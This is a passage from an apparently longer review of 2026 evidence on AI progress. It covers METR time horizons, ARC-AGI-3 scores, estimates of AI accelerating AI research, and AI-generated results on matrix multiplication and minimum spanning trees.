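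The index has no natural zero, so a score of 174 doesn't mean twice the ability of 87. A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, below the 167 of an earlier version of Fable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, but not on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

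METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a more intuitive unit, the time skilled people take to complete a task. It records this time for a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* By METR's rule of thumb, a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

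Measurement became harder as models reached the longest tasks. In January 2026 Cotra, now at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, abandoned that forecast in March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. The set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least sometimes. The model's true horizon could therefore have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress.

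The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the human times were estimated and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But a tenfold increase in the horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

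*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer tasks and some that need judgement. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse on the others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

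Ordinary work shows a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from the capabilities index with companies' data on their own research tasks. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this difference may come from converting one measure into another, but its size is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI can take over.

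ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with something new, using small games without instructions in which players must work out the rules and the goal. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The difference between Astra's two scores shows how much results depend on the software around a model. Developers had also known the format since March, so a high score in November is weaker evidence of coping with novelty than it would have been at launch. The adapted setup also can't measure further improvement, because Astra already has a perfect score on it.

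### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI helps to build its successors, progress will be faster than past rates suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. The team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check that estimate.

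Doubling the pace of AI progress would take far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capability depends on better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. If finding methods depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so labour must rise four- to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold to allow for ideas becoming harder to find, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. That agreement is only modest support, because people can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

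A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit from reasoning models as OpenAI, but later. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI assistance is now the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep rising, whereas a late benefit from reasoning training would leave it at the new level.

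### New techniques from AI

AI has begun to produce new methods. Two results from the same week in November 2026 concern problems that computer scientists had studied for decades.

The first is matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers by the school method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it repeatedly to larger grids lowers the exponent to about 2.81. Others lowered it to about 2.3755 by 1990 and 2.3713 by 2024. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Andreas Maier describes the proof in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). It covers a faster method, which OpenAI had published in October, and shows that no method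 can have a lower exponent. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

The drop from 2.3713 to 2.25 equals about 15 years of progress at the average rate since 1969, or about a thousand years at the rate since 1990. Both figures exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The drop may not make AI training cheaper, because the exponent leaves out constant factors, which made the earlier record-holding algorithms useless in practice.

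The second result concerns minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect every point in a network. In the 1990s, researchers found a linear-time method that relied on random choices. The best method without random choices was very nearly linear. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time method that needs no random choices. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified those ideas.

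Both problems belong to the kind of exact computation in which Sherry and Thompson found discovery slowing after the 1970s. A forecaster who extended that slowdown would have expected neither result. The historical record reflects how many people worked on a problem, how long they took to think of an idea and whether they tried it. All of these can change once a company can run thousands of copies of a model on a problem. The same objection applies to the insight model's straight line and to waiting times counted from the transformer.

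AI's own record is too short to replace the human one. Mathematics is unusually favourable for AI because a program can check a proof, while a new learning method needs expensive experiments and judgement about which ones to run. Neither November result is a new way for machines to learn, so they don't yet show how quickly AI could find the ideas that Tsvi thinks are missing.
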